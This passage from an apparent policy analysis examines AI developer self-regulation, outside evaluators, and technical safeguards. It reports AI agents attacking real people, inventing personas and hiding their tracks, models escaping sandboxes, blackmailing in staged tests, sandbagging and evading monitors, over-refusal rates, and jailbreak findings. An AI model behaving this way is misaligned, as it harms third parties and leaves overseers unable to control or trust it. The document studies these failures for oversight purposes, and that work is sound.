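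Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice. Developers also held back releases and training runs in 2026, which counts in their favor, though most of those decisions went beyond anything they had promised.

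The burdensome promises that developers kept mostly required them to add a filter or give up a sale. None required a company to let a competitor overtake it permanently. The pledge to pause might have required that, and the leading companies weakened it.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies made similar promises a generation earlier. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and in the late 1980s their main trade association began a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to promise to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. But the association didn't send outside inspectors to check, and companies that fell short faced few consequences.

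In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care improved their emissions records faster than other companies. They took the toxic emissions that American plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its industry. Members did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to take part. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

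Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that the programme had raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but in a companion study they found that it had cut industrial accidents by about two thirds. The results probably differ because an accident damages the owner's plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

If AI developers behave the same way, they'll more reliably keep promises that protect their own business than promises that protect strangers. Their low scores for guarding model weights seem to count against this, since the theft of a model would seriously harm its owner, but developers may be guarding their weights without saying how. Promises to prevent loss of control are harder to classify. Loss of control would harm developers along with everyone else, but each developer may think a rival is more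 likely to cause it.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a federal law made chemical plants report their emissions, whether or not their owners had promised anything. Wang and colleagues could use only what the AI companies chose to publish.

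## What rival and outside reviewers can find, and what they may publish

A reviewer with access to a company's models, records or staff can look for information the company chose not to publish. But the company decides how much to show the reviewer, and often how much of that the reviewer may publish.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misbehaviour, and both published their results on 27 August. This is the clearest case so far of peer review between frontier developers. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its in-house tests and relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the other's work.

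Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. A version of Claude that complies with almost any request played the user, invented a setting and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 graded the conversations, usually with no indication of which model it was grading.

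GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly on tests of misuse. When custom instructions encouraged them to comply, they gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make bombs or plan terrorist attacks, often after one direct request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but usually took more persuading. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most tests. It also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. In a staged scenario that gave the models a chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%.

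OpenAI (2025) tested whether two Claude models would put their developer's instructions above a user's, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), invent facts, or scheme. Both matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret. They refused up to 70% of the questions in the tests for invented facts, which avoided errors but made them less useful. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, though in one test the gap disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

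These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI's testers had found some of their trick conversations by testing OpenAI's own models, so Claude had an advantage on them. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults and had to alter them for o3 and o4-mini. It also ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, where GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Neither company claimed to offer a precise comparison.

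The developers seem to have learned less from the exchange than the public did. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. But the public learned from a competitor that models already on sale would help plan an attack, a fact OpenAI had little commercial reason to publicize.

All six models were already public, so neither company could have stopped a release, whatever it found. Outsiders also learned nothing from the tests about how either company trained its models or used them internally, and the Hugging Face attack a year later began inside OpenAI. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which Anthropic hadn't been able to test.

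Neither company appears to have published a second exchange. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They thought releasing the tests for anyone to use would often work better. Open tests reach more developers, but a developer can also train its models to pass them.

Rivalry also limited access to models. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. Anthropic kept access open for evaluation and safety work, so the two companies could still test each other's models.

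### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators avoid some of these problems, because they don't work for a competitor and can look at far more than a finished model. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. Reuters reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

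Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The restriction on architecture could matter a great deal, because a developer might adopt a design in which a model does more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. That would make misbehaviour harder to monitor, and METR's team might notice that monitoring had become less effective but struggle to find out why.

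Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Other evaluators have weaker rights under the three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up.

| Tier | What evaluators see | Who decides what they publish | Evaluator |
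|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can dispute | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may give the group more freedom afterwards. Starting a new evaluator on a small job is reasonable, but letting Anthropic approve the review's text is less so, because readers who see "independent review" may not know that the company could have blocked it. First-tier reports should state prominently that the company had this power.

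Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models. Faculty is a less comfortable case. It is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic announced it in September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture makes money by helping other businesses use AI, so it has good commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

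Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six reviewers will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right, since METR's investigators had to hand much of their reading to AI agents after a single incident in July. Krell still prefers the arrangement to nothing, and wants to see whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

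### The fight over publication

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR.

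Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic says that returning evaluators control their own methods and conclusions, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it never sought the right to approve the full text of reports and redacts only confidential information.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could be very useful to another, and evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But the same facts can be both trade secrets and evidence of danger. If a developer finds a way to make its models improve twice as fast, both its rivals and anyone trying to judge the risk would want to know how.

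Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, shares Karpf's worry that evaluators will avoid offending the developer that lets them in. She told Reuters that they know their access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research admitted something similar about their report on the July incident. They stood by its findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted it. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell how much milder the report became as a result.

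In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that set out minimum conditions for outside reviews: broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. It would be hard to accuse a developer of retaliation for not inviting a critical evaluator back, because the developer could always give another reason.

### What METR has published since

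METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer usually decides alone, under its own framework, whether its models have crossed such a threshold, so a second opinion is valuable, although Anthropic can still overrule it.

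On the same day, METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the details. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. METR also reported that staff using the most capable internal model claimed to be, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure deserves much less weight, since people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken otherwise.

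Outsiders couldn't have made this estimate, because much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had never released. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. By contrast, METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September lasted ten business days and used five tasks. METR (2026) reported that the test did not try to assess the model's alignment, and that Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

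The deeper access came with heavy redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list what was missing, but outsiders can't check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the same argument would justify hiding almost any evidence about acceleration. A government body with secure facilities could read the full version without publishing it.

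McCandlish adds that this assessment began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the assessment, a wider right than the October terms give it, so we can't judge from these redactions how those terms will work. A better test will come when METR's embedded team finds something that would embarrass Anthropic but give its rivals no technical help.

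METR also works on OpenAI's systems. In October, one of its employees and one from Redwood reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of attacking it. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Both companies presumably wanted their monitoring to work and had capable people building it, so these exercises are good evidence that outsiders find faults insiders miss.

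### OpenAI's matching pledge

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four groups that study AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Each group gets access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its assessment requires, whereas an employee can look around.

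Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's training gave its models reasons to subvert their developers, whether the models have tried to, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

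This condition protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding. It also makes it hard to report things only employees know, such as that a manager ignored a warning and left no record. The pilot could still produce excellent technical work, but it is much less suited to finding out whether OpenAI's executives listen to their safety staff, which is what the public most needs to know after July.

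### Why access limits what reviewers find

A reviewer who can only send a model questions and read its answers can't easily tell whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Models sometimes recognise a test. *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*, a paper from the data company Scale, describes a scenario designed to tempt Claude Opus 4 into blackmail. The model's written reasoning identified the scenario as a test, and did so again after the researchers changed the names. Its reasoning stopped mentioning a test only after they added routine emails and made the clues subtler. This doesn't prove that suspicion made Opus 4 behave better.

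Reviewers with more access can compare test results with records of what the model did in ordinary internal work. If they can see the training data, they can check whether the developer trained the model on similar tests. If they can talk to staff, they may hear about an experiment that nobody wrote up.

Even a reviewer with full access can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of its tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* randomly chosen records is (1 − *r*)^*n*. A reviewer who reads 1,000 records and finds nothing can be 95% confident only that *r* is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a developer that runs 10,000 agents should expect about 30 to misbehave. Reviewers can do better by searching for suspicious records instead of sampling at random, but only if they know what to look for.

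In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that talk of auditing developers puts "the cart before the horse". An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but nobody has an accepted way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She therefore wants developers to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even testing what models can do is getting harder.

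### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The strongest precedent for peer review comes from American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there recovered in time, but the lesson never reached those who needed it at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to it.

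INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends about two weeks on site. They watch operators and maintenance crews work, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's written criteria. Then they present their findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive. The company has to say how it will fix the problems, and the next team checks whether it did. INPO also gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

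The public never sees the ratings, but other chief executives do. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a private annual meeting where they learned every plant's score. An executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues who believed that one more serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

Insurance and federal regulation add to the peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require plant owners to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO would have great difficulty operating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read INPO's reports at the plant, keeps its own inspectors at every site, and can shut a reactor down.

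That last power was needed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, INPO told the company's board that the plan was inadequate, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO knew what was wrong before the regulator acted, but the company heeded its advice far more once the plant was losing money every day.

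American plants became much more reliable under this system. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. We can't give INPO all the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners make more money when their plants keep running. INPO's teams and the regulator's resident inspectors also both missed serious corrosion at Davis-Besse. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

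### Resident bank examiners

Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is the government examiners who work inside large banks. They can demand almost any record. The public doesn't see their ratings of banks, just as it doesn't see the ratings of nuclear plants. But their agencies can impose the fines Karpf mentions, remove executives, and order a bank to change its practices, so examiners can get a bank to respond without publicity.

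Bank examiners' record suggests that access alone is not enough. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from its London office, although American regulators had roughly 100 staff working inside the bank. Krell's demand for more people is reasonable, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone looked in the right place. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did look in the right place, but the bank still had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix them.

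Examiners can also grow too close to the people they watch. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its staff were often too deferential to bankers. Agencies respond by moving examiners between banks every few years. AI evaluators may need to rotate too, but there are few of them, and someone who has just learned how Anthropic works is hard to replace.

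### What AI reviewers lack

No regulator, insurer or similar body backs AI evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. No American law requires frontier developers to carry insurance comparable to a nuclear plant's, and no insurer requires a good review for coverage. The law Amodei wants would mandate audits and give evaluators the backing of a regulator.

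The fight over publication matters so much because reviewers like METR lack the power to punish or stop a developer. INPO can keep its ratings secret because they reach people who can punish a bad plant. METR mostly has to rely on the public, which can complain, take its business elsewhere or press Congress to act. If a developer redacts the evidence that would have alarmed people, the review loses most of its effect. A developer that wants more secrecy should therefore agree to have the findings read by someone with the power to stop it.

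AI reviewers also lack INPO's long experience of good practice. Nuclear engineers in 1979 already knew a great deal about how reactors fail and how a competent crew runs one, so visiting peers could recognise bad work. AI evaluators can recognise careless security or an ignored alarm, and they should start with those. They know much less about how to judge whether a model's good behaviour is sincere.

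Competition is the hardest difference to remove. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to train its operators. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and neither would let the other's engineers look around freely for two weeks. METR could do part of a peer reviewer's work, since it now has agreements with both companies and can recognise when one has solved a problem that the other still has. But Reuters reports that one safeguard under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would be a sensible way to protect trade secrets if it applied to individuals, but if developers applied it to whole organisations, they would lose the reviewers best placed to carry a warning from one company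 to the next.

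## Whether technical safeguards hold

METR can warn a developer that a model is dangerous, but its staff can't step in each time somebody asks the model for help with a cyberattack or an agent finds a way out of a test. The outcome then depends on the developer's technical safeguards. Developers use several kinds at once because every kind sometimes fails.

### Five kinds of safeguard

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and stay within the limits its users set. Filters are separate programs that check requests, answers or the model's internal activity, and block whatever looks dangerous. Monitoring tracks an agent through a whole task, since each step of an attack may look harmless on its own. Isolation keeps a model under test away from the internet and other people's computers. Restricted release limits the riskiest abilities to users the developer has vetted.

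| Safeguard | Main risk it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse and to respect limits | Misuse and loss of control | May not carry over to unfamiliar situations |
| Filters | Misuse | Miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones |
| Monitoring of actions | Loss of control, and misuse spread over many steps | Staff may dismiss an alarm, or the monitor may miss the behaviour |
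| Isolation | Loss of control during training and testing | One wrong setting can leave a way out |
| Restricted release | Misuse | Does nothing to restrain the model itself |

Adding safeguards helps much less when they share a weakness. Suppose a filter, a monitor and a sandbox each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the attacks that get past one also get past the others, as many as one in ten could succeed.

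OpenAI's mix of safeguards changes as a model gets closer to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. An agent that answers email or repairs software needs access to real systems, so OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's alignment.

### How a threshold switches safeguards on

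Developers use capability thresholds to decide when to strengthen these layers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

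OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for its next model, Astra, and tightened its controls before it had a firm answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the Critical rating official on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

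OpenAI then had to guard against both malicious users and Astra itself. It trained the model to refuse more reliably, set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and added monitoring that can stop a task. It also left Astra's most advanced cyber abilities out of the general release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get them at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend computer systems.

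The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, and the company deserves credit for acting on a suspicion in August. But a "Critical" designation means that OpenAI must judge its safeguards sufficient. It evidently doesn't mean "too dangerous to release", since the rollout began two days after the designation. A group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, top executives accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

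A developer learns that a model has reached the Critical level by testing it, when some of the development that needed stronger safeguards is already done. Setting an earlier warning level, as Anthropic does for automated research, reduces this problem, but the developer still has to guess how quickly the next model will improve.

### Whether safeguards against misuse are improving

In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would have about even odds of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a request that Astra accepts may still trigger a filter. But a persistent attacker gets many chances, so it helps to look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations.

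Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has found a similar trend as an outside evaluator. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, for biological misuse of the first model, and over seven hours for the second. But they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Seven hours of expert work will put off a casual user but not a well-funded group.

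Technical safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may slow or stop harmless work, including efforts by people to protect their own systems. A developer could block more attacks with stricter filters, but it would lose customers and perhaps leave defenders worse equipped.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI saw what agents may do without some of these layers. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do.

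In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

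AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The agents ran without filters, and Scientific American notes that they did not break out of AISI's sandboxes. The models' training was the layer that failed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The July runs are good evidence that alignment training can't yet replace the other layers.

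### Breaches during misconfigured tests

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's isolation was faulty. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links to Infosecurity Magazine's report that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. Anthropic disclosed these breaches on 30 July and traced them to misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

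Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to one careless company. Isolation depends on people getting many settings right, and a capable agent may find a mistake. The Anthropic case is also worrying because about three months passed between the earliest faulty tests and the disclosure.

### Why these are not everyday failure rates

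Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that rate can't be assumed to hold for agents in general, because AISI had removed safeguards that customers would normally have around a model. Some of its instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its intended scope. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

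The rate also varied widely between models. Going by the figures, agents overstepped in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. These estimates are shaky because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and some agents built on what others had left. AISI also can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

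To measure an everyday failure rate, researchers would have to count failures in a random sample of ordinary tasks, with the usual safeguards on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) comes closer to this. It describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff gave to Codex, the company's coding agent. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the flags cover only misbehaviour that the checks detected, and the tasks came from OpenAI's staff, not its customers.

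### Monitoring and the models that evade it

After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to much more of its internal work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

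The pause rule directly improves on what happened on 27 June, when staff looked at an alert and let the run continue. Staff must now pause unless they have a reason to continue.

OpenAI tested its monitoring system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than a new attack because the engineers already knew what to look for. Better evidence comes from September, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody can count the escapes that monitoring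 missed, however. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

However, much of this monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the "substantial decrease" reported in the model's safety documentation. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating and has more control over what its reasoning reveals. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

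When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, which may limit it to evasion that takes little thought. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, so it doesn't show that Astra hides anything without being told to. But monitoring has to work on models that try to evade it, because those are the ones people most need to catch.

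Forkast connects the decline with "recurrent depth", a design that leaves less legible traces of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI says the design explains little or none of the decline. Outsiders would need detailed knowledge of Astra's architecture to settle this, and Anthropic withholds that information from METR's team.

Less readable reasoning also makes good test results harder to interpret. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the test behind the July attack and left them tempting chances to break into the surrounding systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of trials, while Astra never tried. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or it may have recognised the trap, which is harder to rule out when a model reveals less in its reasoning.

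### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. The model's refusal training comes with the download, but users can weaken or remove it with further training. If researchers find a flaw in Astra's safeguards, OpenAI can fix it for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the old one or make anyone switch.

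A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that involved AISI, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with conventional safeguards, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the request.

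This method would probably work less well for hacking, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing one. Open weights have benefits, including letting outside researchers study a model without asking its developer. But a developer considering publishing a model should test it on the assumption that somebody will remove its safeguards, because it can't guarantee that they will stay in place after publication.

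### Safety cases

A developer can have all of these layers and still not know whether they are enough. Engineers in other dangerous industries deal with this by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer might start from the claim that a training run can't cause serious harm outside the company. They would divide it into smaller claims, such as that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would stop it in time if it did, and give evidence for each.

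*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because it doubts anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

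The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures in the guidelines. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' work. They would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders would not see a model's reasoning, because grading it could teach the model to hide its intentions. The guidelines do not cover internal use or release, but OpenAI has since said that it requires a safety review before either.

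IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist should judge the safety case, each with a veto. The managers in charge of a training run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

Individual vetoes are a good idea because one worried manager could stop a training run without persuading the others. But the managers all work for the company that wants to finish the training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz would ideally also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power doesn't rest with one level of management. He thinks the full plan would be a great improvement on current practice but not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

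Britain's offshore oil industry has stricter rules. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring a safety case for every offshore installation. The operator writes the safety case and can't run the installation until a regulator accepts it.

Having a second organisation check a safety case does not guarantee that it is sound either. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed a serious fire hazard, largely because those involved assumed its long flying record meant it was safe anyway. An independent adviser had not caught the errors.

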